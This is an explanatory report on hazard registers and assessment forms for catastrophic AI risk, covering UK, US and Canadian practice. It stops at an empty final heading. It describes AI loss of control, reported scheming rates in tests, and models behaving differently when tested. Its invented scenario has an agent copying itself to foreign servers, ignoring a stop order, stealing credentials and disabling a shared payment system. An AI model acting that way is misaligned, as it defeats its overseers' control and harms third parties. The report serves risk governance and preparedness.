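# Hazard registers and assessment forms for catastrophic AI risk

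## What a hazard register records

A hazard register is a maintained list of conditions that could lead to harm, with one entry per hazard and the same fields in every entry. Engineers often call it a hazard log, and a list of risks rather than hazards is usually called a risk register. Factories keep such lists for machinery, and governments keep them for floods and epidemics. Governments and AI developers now also use them for catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage.

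The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a risk register as a repository of risks, their priority, their owners and the plans for reducing them. Registers are common in many industries, including cybersecurity, and companies sometimes keep one to satisfy a regulator. The review lists the register under governance, alongside incident reporting and whistleblower protection, rather than among the methods for analysing risk. That seems right, because people use testing, modelling and argument to work out how dangerous something is, then record the result in the register with the name of whoever has to act on it.

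### Hazard, cause, harm, risk and safeguard

People mix up "hazard", "cause", "harm" and "risk" in ordinary speech, but a register is hard to read without distinguishing them. Thacker (2012) distinguished them in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing for American defence engineers, using the example of a sharp edge. On a freshly cut steel panel in a metal workshop, the sharp edge is the hazard, even when the workshop is empty. The cause is the mechanism that turns the hazard into an accident, in this case a bare hand brushing against the edge. The harm is the cut. The risk is a judgement of how likely such a cut is and how severe it would be.

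A safeguard is any measure that prevents the accident or limits the damage. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), the standard that Thacker was explaining, ranks safeguards from most to least effective. The best is a design without the hazard, such as a panel with a rolled edge. It is followed by design changes that lower the risk, engineered devices such as a guard, warning devices, and a last group of signs, procedures, training and protective gear such as gloves. For the two worst classes of accident, the standard advises against relying on the last group alone.

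Civilian standards use similar definitions with one extra term. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, take theirs from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The international standard ISO 31000 defines risk much more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that this covers opportunities as well as losses, and they prefer the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The choice affects what a register contains, because a company that follows ISO 31000 can properly enter a lost customer and a mass-casualty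 event in the same register.

The military definition of an accident (a "mishap" in the standard) covers only unintentional death, injury and damage. Much of the worry about AI concerns people deliberately using it to build weapons or attack computer networks, so anyone who borrows the format has to widen the definition first.

### The fields of an entry

Names and order vary between organisations, but a blank entry looks roughly like this.

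| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number or code that stays with the entry |
| Hazard | The dangerous condition or source |
| Causes | The mechanisms that could turn it into an accident |
| Consequences | The harm that could follow |
| Likelihood | A probability, or a verbal band such as "remote" |
| Impact | A severity band |
| Safeguards | Measures in place or planned |
| Owner | The person or body answerable for the entry |
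| Status | Where the entry stands, for example open, accepted or closed |
| Review date | When someone must look at it again |

The Department of Defense standard requires less than this in one respect and more in another. Each entry must record the hazard, the possible accidents, the risk assessments, the safeguards considered and those chosen, the status, verification that the risk has fallen, and who accepted the remaining risk. Thacker compares this compulsory list with the one in an optional task and shows that only the optional list includes the causal factor and the person responsible for action. Neither includes a review date. A contractor could therefore meet the minimum without recording why an accident might happen or who is supposed to prevent it.

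The standard provides for several risk assessments of each hazard, whereas a form with one likelihood box and one impact box suggests only one. The initial risk is the first assessment and stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level that the programme manager plans to reach. The event risk applies to one configuration of the system during one event, such as a test or its first use in the field. Thacker's fuller template adds the current risk. Without these distinctions, a reader who finds "medium" in an entry cannot tell whether it describes the hazard before the safeguards, after them, or at the manager's target level.

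### Where the format came from

American military engineers gave the format much of its present shape. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) named early identification and control of hazards as the main contribution of a safety programme, and the department's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) had a separate clause on tracking hazards and the remaining risk. The standard is still in use. Slides on the website of NDIA, an American defence-industry association, record a September 2023 amendment and a working group that must recommend whether to revise the standard or replace all or part of it with a non-government one.

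Space programmes adopted the method directly. *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019), from the US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, adapts the military standard to the Center's own systems. The link to nuclear power is looser. The American nuclear regulator has a copy of the 1977 edition in its files, which shows little more than that it knew of the standard. British nuclear engineers had their own tradition, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case in that industry to 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the hazard record supplies part of that evidence.

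International standards bodies have since written the general version. Most of their risk standards include recording and reporting at every stage of the process. Ziosi and colleagues caution that AI-specific standards mostly address narrow systems, because committees drafted them before general-purpose models arrived.

### What "catastrophic" means

The word "catastrophic" covers very different amounts of harm. In the Department of Defense standard, a hazard is catastrophic if it could kill one person or cause a loss of $10 million. Writers on AI use the word for much greater harm. Clymer and colleagues' influential 2024 paper on safety cases sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses the term loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several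 million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and includes human extinction.

A threshold also determines which hazards are entered. Feakins and colleagues discuss goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards a goal that fails to capture what they wanted. Engineers already regard this as a hazard. If the register admits only catastrophic hazards, it is unclear whether the flaw counts once someone can foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming against its makers. It is also unclear who decides. A conventional safety engineer would record the flaw early and revise the severity later, which has the advantage of putting it on the register before the evidence is dramatic.

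### An entry for loss of control

Loss of control is the hazard that fits the register format least well. The 2026 Safety Report defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. The entry below is an invented example for a developer that runs AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside its own network.

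| Field | Entry | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | LOC-01 | Easy |
| Hazard | A capable AI agent whose goals conflict with its developer's intentions, with access to code, accounts and computing power | Easy to write; its presence in a given model is partly a guess |
| Causes | The agent evades oversight; staff hand it decisions and stop checking them | Kinds known, relative weight a guess |
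| Consequences | Severe damage that is hard to contain, up to permanent loss of human control | Guess |
| Likelihood | "Remote", by expert judgement | Guess |
| Impact | Catastrophic | Easy to enter, hard to size |
| Safeguards | Safety training, restricted access, output filters, monitoring of the agent's reasoning | Easy to list, effect partly a guess |
| Owner | A named executive | Easy |
| Status | Open | Easy |
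| Review date | Before the next model goes into use, and within three months | Easy |

The clerical fields take a minute to fill in, but the fields that determine how much attention an entry gets rest on guesswork. Once filled in, both kinds look the same. A column like the third one above would be easy to add and would prevent a good deal of misreading.

In Thacker's scheme, loss of control is what happens between the source and the outcome. An entry headed only "AI loss of control" therefore leaves out the condition that an engineer could inspect today. In the table, that condition is misalignment, a conflict between a system's goals and the intentions of developers, users or society. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, a trade-press summary, quotes the Safety Report's view that misalignment makes loss of control more likely.

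Definitions of loss of control differ too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, a much broader definition than the Safety Report's. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date", and read literally it covers even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to a literature that rarely explains what being in control consists of. The definition largely determines the likelihood an assessor enters on the form, because loss of control is frequent and usually minor under the broad definition but still hypothetical under the narrow one.

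Under the narrow reading, there is no accident rate to consult. Under the military standard, representative data are preferable, but verbal bands are allowed where no such data exist, so "remote" is permissible here. Choosing it still means taking a side in an ongoing dispute. According to Security Management, the Safety Report found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

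The causes field involves a similar hidden choice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adopts a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the system. These need different remedies, since monitoring an agent for deception doesn't help if a manager has stopped reading its output. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds the possibility that humans lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A careful registrar would probably split LOC-01 into two or three entries.

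Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed three bands for the consequences, which *Signals in the Noise* summarises. Deviation causes harm below the level of national consequences. Bounded loss of control does severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The entry above spans the upper two. Even the permanent cases would vary, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows that some irreversible losses of control would not end in extinction. The impact field reduces these differences to one word. Existential catastrophe is also difficult for any scheme to score, because even a negligible chance of it appears to make the severity infinite, as Feakins and colleagues observe.

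Safeguards are easier to document, and some have been measured. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining scheming may be part of the risk the developer accepts. However, these figures come from tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. The percentages belong in the entry as evidence of how the agent behaves in tests, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves when working in the developer's network.

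A company can easily name an owner for a hazard, and the owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Outsiders have little means of checking that decision. The Safety Report finds no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

### Three records with different jobs

Organisations keep at least three kinds of safety record, though people often use "register" for any safety paperwork. The three differ mainly in when someone fills them in.

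A hazard register is kept continuously and exists before any harm has happened. An assessment form is filled in for one decision, such as whether to begin a project or release a model. It is a fixed set of questions, and the answers determine how much scrutiny follows. Koessler and Schuett discuss the most similar tool, the checklist, which they describe as a standardised questionnaire with open or closed questions. They consider it useful for routine decisions that many people make separately and whose risks may add up.

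An incident form is filled in after an event and states what happened, why, and what will stop it from happening again. The Safety Report describes incident reporting for AI as documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm. Taken literally, this excludes near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

Information from the register, incident forms and assessments should feed into one another. If someone in the workshop cuts a hand, the incident form shows that the register's "remote" rating was wrong, and the next purchasing assessment includes a question about panel edges. The Department of Defense standard explicitly covers the step of revising the register. When accident reports or user feedback reveal a new hazard or a different level of risk, the responsible authority has to accept the revised risk afresh.

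AI developers already produce much of the information that goes into a hazard log. Feakins and colleagues consider them well placed to keep one because they run evaluations and publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. But a hazard log has to cover the system from early design to retirement, not just at release.

### Cause and action, in safety and in law

In safety work, a cause is a mechanism that triggers a hazard, and an action is a step that removes the hazard or reduces the risk. After an accident, the step is usually called a corrective action. Both words can suggest blame, but a form can list a cause and an action without anyone being at fault. On the workshop's incident form, for example, the cause is a bare hand on an unguarded edge, and the action is to order panels with rolled edges.

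In law, a cause of action is the set of facts that entitles someone to bring a lawsuit, or "action". If the worker with the cut hand sues for negligence, the court will consider whether the employer owed a duty of care and breached it, and whether the breach caused the injury. The incident form may serve as evidence on some of these points, but a completed "cause" box does not establish a cause of action. The box still matters when nobody has a claim. A worker who catches a sleeve on the edge and escapes unhurt has no injury to sue over, but the safety engineer has the same cause to record and the same panels to replace.

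## How an AI hazard gets onto a government register

The National Risk Register is the British government's public list of the most serious emergencies that could hit the country, from floods to terrorist attacks. It is written for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026). Seven of the risks are new. Loss of control of AI is not among them, although a member of Parliament had asked in February whether it would be included. The guide describes AI as something that makes other emergencies worse, and as a long-term trend that officials assess in a separate document. AI is treated this way mostly because of the rules for admitting risks to the register.

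### From the classified assessment to a public entry

The register is the public version of a secret document, the National Security Risk Assessment, in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. According to the guide, officials left some highly sensitive areas out of the register or gave them no entry of their own. A hazard can therefore pass every test and still not appear in public, so its absence from the register doesn't prove that the government hasn't assessed it.

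Officials ask government departments, the devolved governments, scientists, independent experts and practitioners which risks belong on the register, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Each risk then goes to a lead department, which handles the subject day to day and estimates how likely the risk is and how much damage it would do. When it introduced the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office counted 25,000 pieces of data in the round that officials had finished the previous autumn.

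The owning department also has to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Nobody can score a risk such as "river flooding" until the department specifies its severity, because the term could cover anything from a wet field to a flooded city. The 2026 river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. An older method paper for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, calls for a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible" and based on suitable background information.

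Once the scenario is fixed, the department scores it. The department assesses how likely accidents and natural hazards are within five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism, the period is two years, because the people behind them can change their plans quickly. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the result. The panels draw on government, industry, charities, universities and local responders, with the stated purpose of avoiding groupthink. Outside experts therefore have a say over both the list and the individual entries.

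The older method paper also notes that a proposed risk may be described too specifically for officials to complete parts of the assessment, or may have too little evidence behind it to be assessed at all. Loss of control can run into both problems. A detailed description, specifying the model and how it escaped, covers only one of thousands of possible scenarios. A looser description avoids that problem but makes it harder to say what would count as evidence. Floods don't present this dilemma because officials can draw on centuries of past floods.

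### Why officials treat AI as a chronic risk

British officials divide risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually wears away the economy, security or way of life. The register is for acute risks. *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), a written answer from the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, describes these as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". He can't have meant "likely" in its ordinary sense, since the register has a band for events with less than a 0.2% chance. The period matters more, because an assessor who must look no further than 2031 will find little to assess in a hazard that most people expect in the 2030s.

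The guide gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The main assessment of AI is therefore in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a July 2025 companion volume covering 26 risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science devised a new method for it because they judged that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic problems with no clear end. Their analysts reviewed the literature and had officials and academics challenge their review. The analysts then used existing government scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

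The resulting AI entry is four pages long and reads more like a briefing than a line in a hazard register. It includes a definition, a summary of the evidence, vulnerabilities, example safeguards and a diagram of connections to other risks, but no likelihood band, impact score or named owner. The safeguards include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but according to the volume's introduction, the examples in the volume may not represent current policy.

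The AI entry concentrates on frontier systems and covers biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, child abuse imagery, lost jobs, a shrinking tax base and an arms race between states. It does not mention loss of control, but comes closest in its definition, which says that rapid advances may outpace safety measures. Three months after publication, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual threat update that his organisation needed to think about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. The House of Lords Library set out his remarks in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026.

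The entry labels AI as a whole a chronic risk, which is reasonable for much of what it describes but does not suit active loss of control. Bias and unemployment do their damage over years, and no emergency service could respond to either. The label also suits passive loss of control, since people hand over decisions gradually. But an agent that evades its operators does so on a particular day, and somebody has to respond that day.

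The government could separate them as it does for climate change, which is also on the chronic list, while the emergencies it makes worse, including heatwaves and three kinds of flooding, have their own acute entries. A planner who wants to know what a hotter climate might do to a city next summer can look up entry 51. The guide points to no equivalent acute entry for an emergency caused by an AI system itself.

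Infrequent updates are a further problem. The Chronic Risks Analysis is a snapshot, according to its foreword, and a new one is due before the end of this Parliament, which can run until 2029. According to the AI entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. If that is roughly right, a four-year interval is less suitable for AI than for slower-changing risks such as soil erosion.

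### AI inside the cyber entries

AI still reaches the register through entries about other risks. At every update, the owner of an acute risk has to show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in that event or make it worse. The clearest case is cyber attack. According to the UK Government's guide, AI can automate the launching of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people attempt them. Defence Online (2026), a trade outlet, put AI first among the changes behind the new edition, ahead of extreme weather and hostile interference.

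Four of the seven additions concern digital systems. They are a cyber attack on data infrastructure, disruption of data infrastructure from other causes, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024. The other three are interference in democracy, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

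Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes several of the new entries. In the data infrastructure attack, intruders break into one or more colocation data centres, where many companies rent space for their servers. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. Assessors put the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact at "moderate", which here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water attack, which gets the same scores, malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. The magazine also counts an attack on police systems as new. That would make eight additions, which doesn't match the guide's list.

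The water scenario is the same whoever wrote the malware, which is a point in the government's favour. According to the guide, the country prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. Hospitals and care homes that know how to manage on water tankers can do so whether a criminal gang, a foreign state or an AI agent outside human control shut off the supply.

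The cause still affects how responders can end the emergency. Police can arrest a gang, and diplomats can put pressure on a state. To stop an AI agent, responders would have to find every copy, persuade the hosting companies to switch off machines, and get technical help from the developer. A plan written for human attackers may include none of these steps.

Likelihood bands can also hide AI's effect on a risk. If AI doubled the chance of the data centre attack from 6% to 12%, the entry would stay in the 5–25% band, and a reader comparing two editions would see no change in the score.

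Deliberate misuse of AI fits this arrangement fairly well. The Chronic Risks Analysis connects AI to cyber attack and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, noting that someone might use a frontier model to design a bioweapon. The register already has entries for such attacks, so officials can record that kind of misuse there. But they have to record the risk of an agent acting against its operator's wishes, with no human attacker involved, in an entry about something else.

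### The science department's own register

Asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would in *Artificial Intelligence*, his answer of 25 February. He pointed out that the 2025 register had mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps an AI Risk Register that covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss of control.

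The British government's register has at least one entry for loss of control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function, which owns the register, in autumn 2023. In 2024 a member of Parliament asked how many AI risks the department had identified and how many it had entered in the register. DSIT gave no figures. It replied that the unit identified and assessed AI risks and worked with the departments that own them. It added that a government white paper had committed it to publishing the register, and that publication would "commence from Spring 2024".

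Little or nothing seems to have been published afterwards, though the later record isn't conclusive. When Jarvis described the register in 2026, he didn't mention a published edition, though pointing to one would have been the easiest way to answer the question. The House of Lords Library's briefing has 44 references, but none is to the register. It supports its account of the unit with a written answer from September 2024 and a government reply to a select committee. Publication "from" a certain spring could also have meant a few extracts that nobody quoted later.

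In a reply of 5 March titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan answered a companion question about how preparation for loss of control is coordinated across government. He named two research programmes. One is the AI Security Institute's research on whether models can and would evade human control. The other is the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with their developers' intentions. He named no plan, exercise or register, although his own department keeps a register.

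Officials have some good reasons to keep parts of such a document private. A frank entry would list the safeguards they consider weak, and a hostile state could use that list. The classified assessment exists for the same reason. But secrecy defeats most of the purpose of a national register. Local responders and companies can't prepare for a scenario they haven't seen, independent scientists can't object that it is too mild or too extreme, and nobody outside government can tell whether the entry has an owner or a review date.

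In its Chronic Risks Analysis, the government lists the effects of end-to-end encryption as a risk but withholds the assessment, noting that officials are still reviewing it. DSIT could make a similar compromise for loss of control by publishing the risk's title, owner and last review date and withholding the rest.

### What the scenario rule does to extremes

If loss of control moved to the public register, the rule on reasonable worst cases would apply to it. That rule suits hazards whose extremes are somewhat worse than their ordinary form, but it suits AI less well, as two hypothetical hazards show.

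In a hypothetical comparison, a river flood has a 4% chance of killing 200 people in the next five years and a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000. A runaway AI system has the same 4% chance of killing 200, but a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Multiplying chances by deaths gives 8 expected deaths from the ordinary case for both hazards. The extreme case adds 1 expected death for the flood and 1,000 for the AI system. A planner who leaves out the extreme case therefore omits a ninth of the flood's expected deaths and more than 99% of the AI system's. With only the ordinary case recorded, the two register entries would look identical, each showing 200 deaths and a 4% likelihood.

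The rule removes unlikely versions of a risk but doesn't exclude a risk for being unlikely, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) makes clear. For example, the register includes a national power outage, which it rates as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact. The rule's effect on an AI hazard therefore depends heavily on how officials define the entry. If they treat permanent loss of control as one version of "AI incident", the rule will probably remove it. If they give it its own entry, the rule can remove only versions that are even worse.

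Such boundaries can keep a worse version of a hazard off the public list. For nuclear war, the guide lists "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", which would be a catastrophe but a milder one for Britain than a war in which it takes part. Officials may well hold a worse scenario in the classified assessment.

Covid-19 showed how a single scenario can mislead. Before 2020 the government had built its reasonable worst case for a pandemic on influenza, as the Cabinet Office now acknowledges. A severe influenza pandemic was plausible, but the government was wrong to let it stand for every other disease that might spread. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on one for each risk.

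The government has changed a good deal in response. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of disease transmission. The 2026 register includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, though the guide warns that the true share could be higher or lower. Officials have also run the country's largest pandemic exercise. According to the UK Government's update on its response to the Inquiry, the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on emergencies that affect the whole system, while the lead departments keep their role.

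The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) divides health hazards more finely. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) gives each hazard its own reasonable worst-case scenario. The hazards include a novel coronavirus pandemic and are grouped into themes ranging from respiratory disease to infections carried by insects. Each hazard still has only one scenario, but because there are far more hazards, a mistaken assumption about influenza now undermines one entry instead of the whole plan.

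Disease X is a precedent for AI because officials registered it without knowing its cause. They specified the consequences, gave a range of likelihood and told people to prepare. This weakens the objection that loss of control of AI is too poorly understood for the register. The objection keeps some force because epidemiologists can count many past pandemics caused by new diseases, while there is no comparable record for AI. A department could still enter loss of control with a wide range of likelihood and state that the range comes from expert judgement.

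### The American list

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 used severity as the starting point, calling for a federal assessment of risks that could do great damage to civilisation. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, and its report covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change.

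AI is listed as a hazard in its own right in the American report, whereas in the British register it appears mostly as an influence on other entries. Hazards were chosen for the American report because they could be catastrophic. British officials choose emergencies the country may have to respond to within a few years, which is more useful to a county emergency planner but works less well for a hazard with a small chance of enormous harm. But the American report is a study of six hazards, not a hazard register, and it can cover each of them thoroughly without establishing who must act and by when.

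### Writing loss of control as an entry

The British government commissioned RAND Europe to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. In July 2025, RAND Europe recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition of such an incident and on criteria for detecting one. For a register, the definition has to describe an event that would have a national impact, that an emergency response could affect, and that assessors find plausible within the next few years.

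Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control match those requirements closely.

| Degree | What happens | Under the British admission rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Harm below the level of national consequences | Too small, since every entry must have a national impact |
| Bounded loss of control | Severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain | Fits as an acute risk |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent | Probably excluded as a highly unlikely extreme |

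Bounded loss of control is therefore the natural candidate. In an invented scenario, an AI agent working inside a company's network copies itself to rented servers abroad. The operator orders it to stop, but a day later it is still running on machines the operator can't reach. It uses stolen passwords to obtain money and computing power, and in the process disables a payment system that several banks share. Engineers shut down the last known copy after three weeks.

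The test in that description is useful because an engineer can check whether a system is still running a day after its operator ordered it to stop, without having to decide what the system wants or whether it wants anything. The scenario also has an end, so planners can ask how to shorten it from three weeks to three days. The one-day threshold is arbitrary, and a payment network might need one measured in minutes, but an assessor could change it without rewriting the entry.

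The scoring period is harder to choose. If the agent escaped because of a flaw in its training, the event looks like an accident, and the department should estimate its likelihood over five years. If somebody built the agent to resist shutdown, a case the Lords Library's briefing also counts as active loss of control, the risk is malicious and the period is two years. Investigators might not know which it was until long after the emergency. Two entries with the same consequences and different likelihoods would be clumsy, but they would reflect this uncertainty.

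Passive loss of control would stay in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and a future edition should at least mention it. Strict loss of control needs a separate entry, perhaps only in the classified assessment. If officials treat it as an unlikely variation of the bounded scenario, the scenario rule will exclude it, and the score will cover only the case where engineers manage to switch the agent off.

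## Assessment forms that decide how much scrutiny follows

An assessment form uses a fixed set of questions to decide how much scrutiny a project gets. A rule converts the answers into a level, and each level carries duties such as an outside review or a senior signature. Most projects get through quickly, which leaves reviewers free for the few that look dangerous. However, a hazard that the questions don't cover won't raise the level. The form's designer also has to decide how to treat questions an official can't answer, which will come up often with catastrophic AI risk.

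### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire when they automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about mitigation.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
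|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A project's score is its risk points as a percentage of the 169 possible. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). The mitigation questions, which cover safeguards, are worth 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, or 62 points, takes 15% off its risk score, while one that earns 61 gets no deduction. For example, a project with 95 risk points starts at 56%, which is Level III, and the deduction lowers it to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II.

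The impact level determines the department's duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the policy behind the form. Requirements for peer review and human involvement become stricter as the level rises, but legal consultation, testing and a way to challenge decisions are mandatory at every level. 2025 guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows reviewers from other governments, universities, civil society groups or outside companies. Some projects have few extra duties. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed form, lists "None" under training, continuity management and approval to operate.

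Canadian departments complete the form at the start of design and again before the system goes into service, and they have to publish the final version. Outsiders can therefore check the answers, which they can't do with the British science department's AI register.

This form would underrate a catastrophic hazard. The impact questions cover health, rights, economic interests, the environment and whether the effects are reversible, but they carry less than a third of the points. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would score 31%, or Level II. No real system would score zero elsewhere, but even one with maximum points in every area except data would score only 67%, or Level III. These weights suit decisions on benefit claims, where misuse of personal data is one of the more likely harms.

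Uncertainty lowers the score further, because officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points. The missing answer may be trivial for a routine system, but the rule also reduces scrutiny of systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be an easy change and would give departments a reason to find the answers.

In an old draft of the rules, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, Level IV covered systems whose compromise could cause "serious to catastrophic harm", and a department needed specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to run one. The current definitions of the levels don't mention catastrophe. The form also applies only to administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives benefits. An AI agent that maintains a department's computer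 network doesn't make such decisions, so the department might never have to complete the form for it.

### The American test for "high-impact" AI

American agencies apply a single definition instead of adding up points. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition applies even if a person checks the output. The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control and medical diagnosis. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

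An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use: test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer people a review or appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment. The impact assessment must include findings from a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

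The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that compliance would increase the risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Agencies also publish a summary of each waiver, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) makes waivers part of their annual reporting. Limited pilots need no waiver if the officer certifies them.

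Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Waivers have been rare so far, but an agency that relabels a system as not high-impact no longer has to apply any of the seven practices to it. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those changes may well be right, since an office assistant doesn't obviously threaten anyone's safety. The Department of Energy also had one of the few waivers, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had already classed that tool as not high-impact, so the waiver appears to have been unnecessary.

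Officials can also narrow the definition for a whole class of uses. Federal hiring, including pre-employment screening, is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The classification depends heavily on what counts as "a principal basis". Agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the number disclosed as high-impact varied substantially between agencies.

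A catastrophic hazard is more likely to trigger this test than to score highly on Canada's assessment, because the list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the design or use of hazardous biological agents. But there is no category above high-impact, so a system that helps design a dangerous virus would be subject to the same seven practices as the Department of Labor's only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Agencies are supposed to match their effort to the risk from the intended use, which is little help with loss of control because an AI agent's escape from oversight would be unintended.

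The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems or most research, and intelligence agencies don't have to apply the test. Dangerous capabilities could easily appear first in these exempt areas. Neither the Canadian nor the American rules cover private developers unless they supply a government system.

### A template without likelihood

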